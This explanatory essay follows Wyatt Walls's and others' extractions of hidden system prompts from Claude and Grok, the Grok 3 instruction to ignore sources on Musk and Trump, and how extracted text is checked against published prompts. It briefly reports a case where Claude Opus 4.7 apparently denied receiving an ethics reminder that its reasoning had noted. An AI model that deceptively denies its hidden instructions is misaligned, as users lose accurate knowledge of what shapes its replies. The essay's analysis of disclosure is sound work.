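# Wyatt Walls's extractions of Claude system prompts and what they revealed

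## Wyatt Walls and the evidence that an extracted prompt provides

A system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave, and users do not normally see it. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, compares it to a program's settings and says it can set the tone of replies, describe tools the model may use, and supply facts missing from its training data. Wyatt Walls, who posts on X as @lefthanddraft, is one of a number of people who get chatbots to repeat this text as a hobby. He has published hidden instructions from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

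An extracted prompt is a system prompt that a user got the model to repeat. A published prompt is one that the company released itself, as Anthropic has done for Claude's web and mobile apps since August 2024. Anthropic explains in its release notes that the prompt gives Claude current information, such as the date, at the start of every conversation and encourages habits such as putting code in Markdown, a simple formatting notation. The published prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, has a placeholder where the software fills in the date, followed by sections on Anthropic's products, refusals, tone and formatting, the user's wellbeing and the limits of Claude's knowledge. It ends by telling Claude that it is now being connected with a person, and the user's first message follows.

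Developers who use Claude through the API, which lets one program call another, start without this text and either write a system prompt for their own product or use none. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), a later version of the same notes, still states that updates to the app's prompt do not apply to the API. So a prompt extracted from the Claude app is evidence about the app, but a shopping assistant built on the same model may run on entirely different instructions.

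Training changes the model itself, and its effects remain whatever system prompt an operator uses. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon without changing the model. In January 2026 Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a document of over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) that describes the values it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the document had come to light some weeks earlier, when a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own values that was not in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of Claude's training. Even a complete and accurate copy of the system prompt would not have revealed it.

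### Who Walls is

Little is public about Walls apart from his posts. On Bluesky, Walls (2025) gives his occupation as "Tech lawyer" and adds that he "generates plausible bullshit in 6 minute increments", a joke about lawyers' billing units. He directs readers to X, where he is more active.

His Bluesky posts from May to July 2025 also cover other companies' models. On 22 May he linked to a further extract of the system prompt of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in his GitHub collection. He wondered why OpenAI guarded that prompt and not the one for its 4o model. He guessed that the company wanted to protect the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or to prevent misuse, since knowing a system prompt helps people get round it. In June he posted the instructions that Google gives to a small model that summarises the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July, just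 after a jibe about xAI's $30 subscriptions, he quoted persona instructions (the lines that set a chatbot's identity, tone and opinions) for a jealous, codependent girlfriend and called them a "very dark pattern".

In February 2026 Walls said that people anthropomorphise AI too little, the reverse of the usual warning. In May 2025 he had pointed out that human-like behaviour in chatbots often takes a few turns of conversation to appear.

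### The Grok disclosure of February 2025

Walls received press coverage for an extraction from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which Musk promoted as "maximally truth-seeking". TechCrunch reported in *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump and Musk* (2025) that users asked it the following weekend who the biggest spreader of misinformation was. Grok 3 referred in its visible chain of thought to an explicit instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Musk.

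On 23 February Walls posted what looked like the instruction itself. Latin Times' *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Programmed to Refuse Fact-Checking Him* (2025) reproduces the post: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Walls added that the line came from the part of the Grok prompt that returns search results. VentureBeat credited the screenshots to him and reported his concerns about Musk, who was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal agency. Because of that role, Walls suggested that the instruction might raise a problem under the First Amendment, which restrains the government from interfering with speech, and that xAI could become a "propaganda arm of the U.S. government". The First Amendment argument is a stretch because it requires a private company's edit to count as an act of the state, and Musk's government role does not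 obviously make it one.

xAI confirmed the line within a day. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder who ran its engineering, wrote that an employee had pushed the change in the belief that it would help, without asking anyone. In a separate post he said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him further: "Once people pointed out the problematic prompt we immediately reverted it." He also said that Musk had played no part. Nolan credits the discovery to "several X users" rather than to Walls alone.

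The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) discusses what the instruction would mean "if confirmed" in its first update of 23 February, and reports Babuschkin's confirmation in a second update the same day. Until then, the public had only a line of model-generated text and some behaviour that loosely matched it. Grok's reasoning had referred to a ban on mentioning two men, while the line Walls posted was about which sources to ignore. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again, so anyone who first tried that afternoon could have found nothing and taken the screenshot for a fake.

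Babuschkin's posts confirmed that the line had been in the live prompt. He also explained how it got there and said that nobody had approved it and that it was gone. No screenshot could have shown those details, and the public has only xAI's word for them. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review, and another user on X dismissed the explanation as damage control.

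Grok was also an easy case because xAI had little to gain by disputing the prompt's text. The company had left the prompt open for users to read, and Babuschkin said he was glad of that.

### Checking an extracted prompt

An extractor cannot count on a confirmation like that, and the model's output is unreliable evidence of its prompt. The model repeats its instructions by generating text piece by piece with the prompt in its context, rather than by copying a file. The result can be an exact copy, but it can also include invented passages that sound like a system prompt, or a short summary of a much longer original. Weiss, quoted in Willison (2025), was used to seeing Claude models from Claude 4 onward invent sections at the beginning of their system message.

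Repeating the extraction is the obvious safeguard against invented passages, which tend to come out differently each time. Weiss first suspected that Opus 4.5 had invented a section headed "soul_overview". He regenerated the response ten times, and the only deviation was one dropped parenthesis. This was good evidence that the text was real, but it was the document from Claude's training and had never been in the system prompt. Matching copies therefore show that the model has the text from somewhere, but not that the text is in its system prompt.

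Agreement between people working separately is better evidence, since it also guards against one person's editing or fraud. In June 2026 an anonymous user posted a copy of the prompt for Claude Fable 5 under the title *Claude System Prompt* (2026). A second anonymous copy, *System prompt*, opens with the same odd instruction never to use "voice note" blocks. A model is unlikely to make up that line twice, but because both copies are anonymous, nobody can tell whether one person made them or two. The first copy summarizes about 20 tool definitions, the passages that describe what an outside function such as web search does and how to call it. A reader who had only that copy could not judge how Anthropic words these definitions, however faithful the rest might be. The second copy has no condensed sections, according to its preface, where the model promises an exact copy only as far as it can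 transcribe what it has in view and defers to Anthropic's published version for exact wording.

When a company has published its prompt, a reader can compare it with the extracted text. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of prompt extraction across many models, did this for Grok 4.1 Fast, using the official prompt that xAI had put on GitHub. The extracted text scored 0.89 for semantic similarity, where 1 would be a perfect match. It had the right tag structure, the principle of "maximal truthfulness" and correct details about xAI's subscription and API. This suggests that the extraction captured the gist, but a similarity score can stay high when a sentence is missing or reworded. Disputes over what a company told its chatbot are often about a single sentence, such as the Grok line of February 2025, which was about ten words long.

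A match with Anthropic's published prompt is strong support for an extracted Claude prompt, but a line that appears only in the extracted text may still be genuine. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Anthropic published the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 without the tool prompts. More recently, when Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, the model described two circumstances in which it would use the tool, although its published prompt no longer mentions it.

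The remaining source of evidence is the company, which alone knows what it deployed. Its statements are most credible when they admit something embarrassing, as xAI's did. Denials are harder to assess. Cullen (2025) records one in a vulnerability notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws. Responding to a report that its model had revealed a system prompt, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that the supposed prompt and "internal parameters" were hallucinations and that nothing had leaked. This may well be true, since models readily invent such text. But a company that wanted to disown a real prompt could give the same answer, so an outsider would need the other checks to tell the difference.

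A model's statements about its hidden text deserve less trust than the text it repeats. *Does Opus 4.7 generate deceptive denials*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that an ethics reminder had appeared and that nothing harmful was present. A reminder is text that the company adds during a conversation, separately from the system prompt at its start. One message later, the model told the user that there was no such alert. The title raises the possibility of deception, but the post also suggests that reminders may last for only one turn, in which case the model could no longer see the reminder when it answered. Either way, a user who believed the denial would have wrongly concluded that the previous message had no reminder.

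### The Claude text that traces to Walls

One Claude text can be traced to Walls with a date and a model, but it is a reminder rather than a system prompt. On 23 May 2025, he posted on Bluesky that he was extracting "the copyright prompt Anthropic sometimes injects into user messages" from Claude Opus 4, and included an image of the wording. He added that Claude thought he had written the text, an understandable mistake if it arrived inside his message.

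A post from the day before, "The system prompt told it to narc", names neither the model nor the author of the prompt, and nothing marks it as an extraction. His GitHub collection and his far busier X account may contain other Claude texts. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, not Walls, extracted the long Claude prompt of May 2025 that Breunig discussed. Weiss found the training document, and the two copies of the Fable 5 prompt are anonymous. Other Claude prompts in circulation come from an extractor known as Pliny the Liberator.

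Walls's word "sometimes" suggests that he had seen the copyright reminder more than once. Pascal's undated newsletter item, *GPT-4o about Anthropic's mitigation strategy*, is weak further evidence, because it relies on a chatbot's summary of a LinkedIn post about Anthropic adding a copyright warning to messages sent through its API. If the post was right, the practice affected developers as well as users of the app.

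Anthropic's published prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are better evidence that the company adds text to users' messages. In them, Anthropic tells Claude that a set of reminders may appear in long conversations, and that Anthropic adds them to the end of the person's message. Walls had described the same placement some months before, but the published line concerns instructions that Claude may forget over a long conversation and doesn't mention copyright. Anthropic has therefore confirmed the general practice, but not the wording in Walls's image.

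## 2024: short prompts, artifacts and Anthropic's first publication

Anthropic was disclosing Claude's instructions months before August 2024. In early March, Amanda Askell, the Anthropic researcher who later confirmed the training document, posted the system prompt for Claude 3 on X and explained it line by line. Carrigan (2024) reproduces the prompt and her comments in *What makes Claude Claude?*. The prompt has only eleven sentences. Several are routine ones that give Claude's name and maker, the date and a knowledge cutoff of August 2023, and ask for short answers to simple questions and Markdown for code.

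Askell explained that the prompt supplies the date and lets Anthropic adjust Claude's behaviour until the next round of training. The lines on politics were such adjustments. Anthropic had found that Claude refused tasks involving right-wing views somewhat more often than tasks involving left-wing ones, even when both were within the Overton window, the range of opinion that mainstream politics accepts. So the company told Claude to help express any view that a significant number of people hold, even if Claude disagreed, and then to discuss broader perspectives.

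As a side effect, that instruction made Claude a bit more inclined to present "both sides" of issues outside the Overton window, so Anthropic added another line telling it not to imply that controversial topics always have reasonable perspectives on both sides. A separate line told Claude not to stereotype anyone, including majority groups, because it had been worse at noticing harmful stereotypes about them. Askell gave no figures for any of these tendencies, so nobody outside the company can tell how large they were. But her account is believable because a company has little reason to invent a political bias in its own product.

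The prompt ended by telling Claude not to mention this information unless it was directly pertinent. Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from excitedly bringing up its prompt at every opportunity, not to keep the prompt secret. Askell said that "it's trivial to extract the system prompt" and that the company knew this.

The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* focused on another phrase. Anthropic had told Claude to answer questions about events after August 2023 as "a highly informed individual" from that month would, and the article suggested that this made Claude 3 talk as if it were self-aware. Pasting the same prompt into ChatGPT did not have this effect, which The Decoder attributed to OpenAI's own system prompt.

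Training is a more likely explanation. Claude 3 was the first model that Anthropic gave "character training", according to an Anthropic article that Willison quotes. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, produced several answers to each, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic used the rankings to train the trait into the model. The phrase about an informed individual was still in Anthropic's prompt for Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, where it was part of an instruction about dates, as it had been in March 2024.

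### The artifact instructions

An artifact is a document, program or web page that Claude produces in a separate panel beside the chat. The instructions for artifacts were much longer than the whole Claude 3 prompt. The one Claude text that traces to Walls dates from 2025, so the best signed source for these instructions is a programmer who blogs as njpearman. *Claude can't tell you what it's thinking* (njpearman, September 2024) quotes the first step of the procedure. An earlier post, *The Claude Artifacts system prompt (or message)*, goes through the rest, using the prompt that Claude 3.5 Sonnet received in Projects, a feature that stores a user's files and standing instructions. That prompt was over 3,500 tokens long before any uploaded files, as estimated with GPT-4's tokenizer.

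The instructions opened with a definition of artifacts. Isekai Dev Guide's *Learn how to Prompt from The Claude Sonnet 3.5 Leaked System Prompt* reproduces an unsigned copy, in which artifacts are for "substantial, self-contained content" that users might modify or reuse. Lists of good uses and then bad uses followed. In njpearman's reading, the lists treat artifacts as files that the user will want outside the conversation, so an answer that is useful only within the conversation should stay in the chat.

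Immediately before creating an artifact, Claude had to write one sentence judging the content against those lists, and to consider whether it would work just as well in the chat. If the content deserved an artifact, Claude wrote another sentence deciding whether to create a new one or update an existing one. Anthropic called updates the most common case. An update had to reuse the earlier artifact's identifier, presumably so that the app would treat it as a new version. Users did not see either sentence. njpearman never found them in the responses that reached the browser, and concluded that Anthropic's servers removed them.

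Claude then put the content between tags and labelled it with a type. The labels were modelled on MIME types, which web software uses to identify file types, and the app apparently used the labels to decide how to display each artifact. Some types had their own rules. Claude had to leave out the triple backticks that normally mark code in Markdown, and it could style web pages with Tailwind, a library of ready-made styles, but only using the standard values. Anthropic also told Claude to write files out in full, without a comment saying the rest of the code was unchanged, and to lean towards not making an artifact if it was unsure whether something qualified, whether to update an artifact or which type to choose.

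Under these rules, if a user asked for a loan calculator as a web page, Claude would put the page in an artifact. If the user then wanted a green button, Claude would write out the whole page again under the same identifier. If the user then asked what compound interest was, Claude would answer in the chat.

Claude did not always comply. njpearman generally got complete files for the first few turns, but also saw many of the forbidden placeholder comments, and more of them as a chat grew longer. The instruction is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than of what users got. njpearman was also surprised that the prompt had detailed rules for making new files but apparently nothing on how to use files that a user had uploaded.

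### What Anthropic published in August

In late August 2024 Anthropic added the system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku to its documentation. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Anthropic Release Notes* that all three were dated 12 July. The prompts covered only Claude's web and mobile apps. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts winning praise for transparency* (2024) quotes Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, promising to log changes to the "default system prompts" in those apps.

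In a version dated 9 September, Anthropic marked in bold a new instruction for Claude 3.5 Sonnet never to describe purported events after its cutoff as unverified or rumours. The archive still went back to July 2024 when Willison returned to it in April 2026.

The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* reported that system prompts were usually trade secrets at the time and that OpenAI had not released its own. Slashdot's *Anthropic Publishes the 'System Prompts' That Make Claude Tick* quotes Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch, who called the changelogs the first from a major AI vendor and thought they would put pressure on competitors. Wiggers also concluded from the prompts that models without human guidance are "frighteningly blank slates". That is true only if guidance includes training, since character training had given Claude a manner of its own even without a system prompt.

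The prompts for the three models differed considerably. Anthropic gave Haiku a few sentences with nothing about politics, while Opus kept the March lines on widely held views, stereotypes and "both sides". For 3.5 Sonnet, the newest of the three, the company dropped the stereotyping line and no longer asked for broader perspectives after a contested view. It told the model to help regardless of its own views, and not to call a topic sensitive or claim to present objective facts. In March it had asked for "objective information" on such topics. Anthropic restored the stereotyping line in October 2024 in the prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5, so its absence from the Sonnet prompt did not mean the company had lost interest in the problem.

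### Persona and refusal instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The persona instructions in Anthropic's July prompt described Claude as "very smart and intellectually curious" and said it enjoyed hearing what people think. They also told Claude to answer directly, without filler such as "Of course!", "Absolutely!" or "Great!", and specifically not to start a response with "Certainly".

The July prompt's refusal instructions were mostly about how Claude should decline. If Claude could not or would not do a task, it was to say so without apologizing, and to avoid opening with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". The prompt had no list of forbidden subjects such as weapons or malware, so something else, most likely training, made Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuse requests about them.

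Faces were the main exception. Anthropic told Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind", which meant never naming a person from their face or hinting that it recognized them. Claude could describe the picture and ask who was in it. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss that person but could not confirm that the picture showed them. The words "as if" suggest that Claude was able to recognize faces but was told not to, and Willison wondered whether the models might be more capable with faces through the API, where the prompt does not apply. It is impossible to tell from the prompt alone, because Anthropic may also have trained the model to behave the same way.

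By 22 November Anthropic had removed the lines on "Certainly" and apologies. The prompt of that date was for a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and banned other phrases, including "I aim to be direct" and "I need to be honest". It also contained far more on refusals, much of it meant to prevent needless ones. Claude was to help with sensitive tasks, such as analysing confidential data, explaining scammers' tactics for educational purposes or discussing legal tax avoidance, unless the user explicitly expressed an intent to harm. When a request did seem harmful, Claude was to help with the most plausible harmless version of it and ask whether that was what the user wanted.

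### The extracted and published texts compared

The prompt that njpearman described can be set beside the one that Anthropic published for the same model.

| Part of the prompt | njpearman's account | Anthropic's text of 12 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact instructions and two worked examples | Present, and the largest part | Absent |
| General information about Claude | Present | Present, with the same tag |
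| Rules for images, including faces | Present | Present, with the same tag |
| The Claude 3 model family | Present | Present, with the same tag |
| The user's project instructions and files | Present | Absent |
| Closing line on when to mention the prompt | Present | Present, in the same words |

The three tagged sections come in the same order in both texts, and njpearman thought their contents seemed to match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, so it could hardly have learned the July text from the web. The match is good evidence that the model was repeating its live prompt. It also makes the artifact instructions more credible, although their wording can't be checked against Anthropic's text.

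A general prompt could not include each user's own files, so the only real omission was the artifact instructions and their examples. That omission was large, since the published prompt is about 900 words long, perhaps a third of what njpearman estimated for the whole.

Anthropic was probably not trying to hide the artifact instructions. Albert had promised only the "default" prompts, Askell had already said that extraction was trivial, and njpearman expected the company to add the artifact text to its published list soon. Still, someone who read only the release notes would not have known that the app could send Claude much more. Anthropic does not mention in its introduction to the notes that particular features add further instructions.

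### Writing a prompt from failing tests

In December 2024 Askell described the "boring yet crucial" secret of writing a good system prompt, in a statement that Willison quotes in full. The developer first collects messages where the model's default behaviour is not what the developer wants, then looks for a prompt that fixes those responses. The developer then looks for messages where the new prompt is misapplied, corrects the prompt, adds to the test set and repeats the process.

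Anthropic's political instructions from March fit this procedure well. The uneven refusals were the failing cases, and the line about widely held views was the fix. That fix worked badly on issues outside the Overton window, so Anthropic added the line about "both sides".

This supports reading an odd instruction as a sign of a fault it was meant to correct. The ban on "Certainly" very likely exists because Claude kept saying it, and Willison read it that way in August, months before Askell's statement. In May 2025 he went further, comparing system prompts to warning signs and writing that a prompt can often be interpreted as a detailed list of what the model used to do "before it was told not to". The "both sides" line is a partial exception, because Askell said it corrected a tendency that another line of the prompt had made worse.

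Readers can't tell much from a single line about how serious the fault was. Claude might have opened half its replies with "Certainly", or a few testers might have found the word irritating. The line also doesn't show that the fix worked, as njpearman's placeholder comments make clear. Its exact wording may not mean much either, because a developer using this method keeps whatever phrase passes the tests. "Face blind" could be a considered description of what Anthropic wanted or just the phrase that worked best. Askell was also giving general advice, and some lines, such as the date, didn't correct anything.

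Deletions are even harder to interpret. Anthropic may have removed the "Certainly" line because the October model had stopped overusing the word, or because the November prompt's broader instruction to avoid "rote words or phrases" made the specific ban unnecessary. Only someone with Anthropic's test results could tell which explanation is right.

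## 2025 and 2026: tools, citations and the text left unpublished

Anthropic dates its first published prompt for Claude Opus 4 to 22 May 2025. A day later, Walls posted the copyright reminder he had extracted from the same model. The prompt Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5 five months later still did not mention copyright. But the tool instructions that other people extracted in May 2025 cover it at length, so Anthropic was addressing copyright in at least two places that users could not see.

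### Johnson's extraction of May 2025

Ásgeir Thor Johnson's long Claude prompt dates from early May, a couple of weeks before Claude 4. Breunig counted 16,739 words in it, compared with 2,218 in the ChatGPT prompt for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Nearly 80% of Claude's prompt was about tools, and it defined 14 of them.

The model was almost certainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Breunig quotes two lines, one on counting letters and one on classic puzzles, and Willison quotes the same two from the prompt that Anthropic published for that model in February. Both versions contain the same slip, an instruction to quote a puzzle's premises "word for word before inside quotation marks". The model's knowledge cutoff was October 2024, before that text was published, so the model is unlikely to have learned it in training, and Johnson's copy of the published part is very likely genuine. The tool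 sections can't be checked this way. Johnson also keeps several versions of the same prompt, so the word count varies slightly by file.

A tool definition has a name, a description and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. The description for web search is just "Search the web", and the only input is a query. The definition's title, BraveSearchParams, suggests that the search engine is Brave, though the longer search instructions for Claude 4 don't name the engine. The description for searching Google Drive is over 1,700 words long, about the same length as the whole prompt that Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5.

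According to Breunig, the definitions come from servers that use MCP, a protocol that Anthropic invented for connecting models to outside software. He concluded that many tool instructions sit elsewhere in the prompt because the definitions cover how any program should use a tool, while the other sections cover what only the chat app needs. Some of the chat app's instructions look like quick fixes. For example, five loose lines on Google's services include a warning not to assume that an email address belongs to a colleague just because the first name matches. Claude should search for the name and ask the user to confirm.

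### From a question to a cited answer

Later that month, Willison went through the search instructions for Claude 4, which are detailed enough for a reader to trace a single request through them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wants to compare mortgage rates at the major banks.

The tool definition lets Claude search, and the search rules cover when it should. Claude should answer from its own knowledge when the facts are stable, such as how to write a loop in Python, and search when they change, as mortgage rates do. Anthropic suggested two to four tool calls for a simple comparison, five to nine for an analysis of several sources, and ten or more for a report. If a user typed "deep dive", Claude was supposed to make at least five.

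Claude receives the results between tags. Anthropic encouraged it to reason about them before going on, and told it not to thank the user for them, since the user had not sent them. Under the citation instructions, Claude's answer must put any quotation in quotation marks and cite it, and must leave out a source Claude is unsure of instead of making up an attribution.

Copyright rules allowed Claude one quotation per reply, of fewer than 15 words, and barred summaries of 30 words or more that might stand in for the original. They also barred it from reproducing any song lyrics. The user with the mortgage question would get a short comparison in Claude's own words, with citations and at most one brief quotation. Someone who asked for a full summary of one bank's article would run into the same limits, probably without knowing they existed.

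One passage bans extracts of 20 words or more, while others set the limit at 15. Anthropic also repeats three times that Claude is not a lawyer. The repetition might be deliberate emphasis, but the mismatched limits look more like additions made at different times.

Anthropic also told Claude never to apologize for or admit to copyright infringement, even if a user accused it, because Claude is not a lawyer. That is a fair reason not to give a legal opinion but a weaker one for ruling out an apology, and the instruction also protects Anthropic. A user who complained about a copied passage could have taken Claude's refusal to admit infringement as its own judgement of the case.

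### The Claude 4 prompt, published and extracted

Willison got those instructions from a copy of the Claude 4 prompt that Pliny the Liberator had extracted within days of the launch. The copy begins with the same material as Anthropic's published text, and the tool sections follow.

| Part of the prompt | Published by Anthropic | In Pliny's extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's identity, persona and refusal instructions, knowledge cutoff, 2024 election result | Yes | Yes |
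| Ban on "voice note" blocks | No | Yes |
| When to reason between tool calls | No | Yes |
| Search, citation and copyright instructions | No | Yes, 6,471 tokens |
| Artifact instructions | No | Yes |
| Writing styles that a user can select | No | Yes |

The published prompt for Haiku 4.5 covers many of the same topics as the one for Claude 4 and has about 1,600 words, or somewhat over 2,000 tokens. If the published Claude 4 prompt was about as long, the search instructions alone were roughly three times as long as everything Anthropic had published.

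The artifact section had also changed since 2024. Anthropic now told Claude that landing pages should make people stop scrolling, that static designs should be the exception, and that it should lean towards bold colours and layouts. If a user asked for a plain page and got gradients and animation, this instruction may have been the cause, though training could have had the same effect. Anthropic also listed the code libraries that artifacts could use and said that no others were available. Willison knew that artifacts could also load Pyodide, which runs Python in a browser, so even a genuine prompt can contain errors about the product it describes.

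The two anonymous copies of the Fable 5 prompt share a "voice note" line that had already been public for a year in the text Pliny extracted. A forger could have copied the line, or a newer model could have learned it in training, so the match is weaker evidence of authenticity than it seemed. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Pliny also extracted the Fable 5 prompt, so that copy at least has a known source with a track record.

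### Reminders in long conversations

Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, first dated 29 September 2025, mentions reminders in "long_conversation_reminder" tags but does not quote them. It instructs Claude to follow the reminders if they are relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. It also names Anthropic as their source, which may have been meant to prevent the mix-up over authorship that Walls saw in May.

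People who use Claude as a companion have complained about these insertions. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI partner, objects that Anthropic adds them where the user cannot see them. It reports that many people began getting them "all over again" in early 2026. It also says that a reminder arrives once a conversation passes a certain length or once a classifier, a program that screens messages, flags something. That may be right, but a model receives only text and cannot observe what triggered a reminder.

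The LessWrong post *Does Opus 4.7 generate deceptive denials* describes an ethics reminder that followed the user's harmless opening message, so conversation length was evidently not the trigger. Some of the reminder's contents later seemed to surface in the model's reasoning, and when the user pointed this out, the chat ended. This is one person's experience, but the complaint about visibility has some merit whatever the trigger. If a hidden addition to the user's message suddenly makes Claude cautious, the user can't tell that the change came from Anthropic.

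### Refusals, rudeness and the wellbeing rules

In July 2024 Anthropic's prompt had no list of forbidden subjects. By May 2025 the company told Claude 4 not to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with malicious code, even if the person seemed to have a good reason. For child-safety purposes, it defined a minor as anyone under 18, or anyone older who counts as a minor in their region. It also told Claude not to explain its refusals, because explanations came across as "preachy and annoying". In October Anthropic left that line out of the Haiku 4.5 prompt and instead said that Claude could keep a conversational tone while declining.

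Anthropic also dropped the lines on counting letters and classic puzzles when it moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, and Willison tested the change. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly both in the app and through the API, so it no longer seemed to need the counting instruction. It failed a modified riddle in both places, and when Willison restored the old puzzle hint, it still failed without a lot of prodding. Anthropic may have removed the counting instruction because the problem had gone and the puzzle hint because it didn't help, but a few trials aren't enough to confirm this.

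The instructions on insults changed more often. In October 2025 Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to respond normally to a rude user and mention the feedback button. On 19 November it added a different line to the Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 prompts, under which Claude did not need to apologize to someone who was needlessly insulting and could "insist on kindness and dignity". Willison (2025) recorded the same line in the Opus 4.5 prompt.

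Anthropic went further with Fable 5 in June 2026, telling Claude that it could use a tool to end an abusive conversation after a single warning. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Anthropic removed this from the Fable 5.1 prompt in September. In the same prompt, Anthropic told Claude to stay steady, admit mistakes and not become submissive. The model could still describe the tool's rules, apparently because Anthropic had moved them to text that it does not publish. Someone comparing only the published prompts would miss this and conclude that Claude had lost the ability to end conversations.

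For Fable 5.1, Anthropic published a long new section on copyright that forbids Claude to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books, even if a user pastes in the lines one at a time and claims to have written them. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are allowed. Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence, since news had broken within days that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The lawsuit may explain the timing, but it can't explain the ban itself, because Anthropic's search instructions had already forbidden lyrics in May 2025.

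The same section covers pictures that Claude draws with code. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes the video-game character Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Claude the parent's request, it offered the axolotl in nearly the same words as the example. This is unusually direct evidence that a line in the prompt shapes replies, although copying is most likely when the request comes from the prompt itself.

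Other changes in Fable 5.1 concerned vulnerable users. Anthropic added a line telling Claude never to say that self-harm works or helps, even when the person says so first. It also deleted a passage meant to discourage dependence on Claude, which had told the model not to thank people merely for reaching out and not to ask them to keep talking. Anthropic's reason for the deletion is unknown. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, guessed that the old rules may have caused conversations to end abruptly or may have reduced use of the product. Breunig was working from another of Johnson's extractions, which could lack a passage because the model failed to repeat it, but Willison's automated comparison of Anthropic's published texts confirmed the deletion.

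### Formatting, length and the search rule

Soon after Fable 5 came out, thezvi shared a critique of its prompt, written by Fable itself and relayed by Judd Rosenblatt. Two of its main complaints were that a prompt's length measures the failure of training and that "Rules ship without their reasons". The first is too sweeping, because much of a prompt consists of things that training cannot supply. The prompt for Opus 5, for instance, includes a notice about events after its training cutoff. In the text quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic told Claude that it had suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and had restored it on 1 July. Anthropic instructed Claude to confirm this if asked and to treat the controls like any other political topic, without giving its own opinions.

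The complaint about reasons fits the formatting rules better. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to avoid bullet points in reports and explanations but did not say why. Breunig thought Fable 5 was a terrible writer that avoided bullets but wrote as if it were using them, squeezing curt points into dense paragraphs. Breunig partly blamed this rule. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed lists wherever they help with clarity but kept them out of friendly or emotional chats, explaining that formatting makes a conversation feel more formal.

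Anthropic also asked Fable 5.1 for brief answers, with high-level summaries unless the person wants depth, and told it to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig called the ban a hot fix for a habit that Anthropic had failed to train out or had noticed too late. The wording in Johnson's extraction is identical to that in the published text Willison used, which makes the rest of Johnson's copy more credible.

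The search rule is in the unpublished text. For Fable 5, Anthropic still suggested one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, it replaced the whole paragraph with an instruction to use as many calls as a good answer needs and no more. Breunig suggested that newer models follow instructions more closely, so they may have begun to treat a suggested number as a quota. He connected this with the experience of a reviewer, Mike Taylor, who got terrible slides from Fable with an old set of instructions and much better ones after deleting a good part of the instructions. This explanation is plausible, but as Breunig also said, heavier training on search would explain the shorter rule just as well.

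### Disclosure and its limits

When Willison asked Fable 5.1 where the rules for ending conversations came from, it answered that further blocks follow the published prompt, depending on which features are switched on. It listed memory, past chats, web search, citations, artifacts and file creation. Johnson's copy contains a search section, which supports at least the web search item. All of this concerns the September model, whose successor came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

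In its release notes, Anthropic calls the texts its "core system prompts", which implies that there are others, but it doesn't explain there why it leaves them out. The notes also list only one version of the prompt for each model since Opus 4.6 in February 2026, whereas Opus 4 had three between 22 May and 5 August 2025. Anthropic attributes this to each newer model ID being a single fixed snapshot. But the company can edit a prompt without changing the model, so this doesn't show whether such edits have stopped.

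The omissions matter because the missing text affects things users would notice, including whether Claude searches, how many sources it reads, how much of an article it will quote and what kind of web page it builds. Willison called the absence of the tool prompts a big disappointment and asked Anthropic to publish them, mainly because they serve as a manual for the product. Pliny had the Claude 4 text within days, so leaving the prompts out of the notes does little to keep them secret and mostly deprives readers of a copy they can trust.

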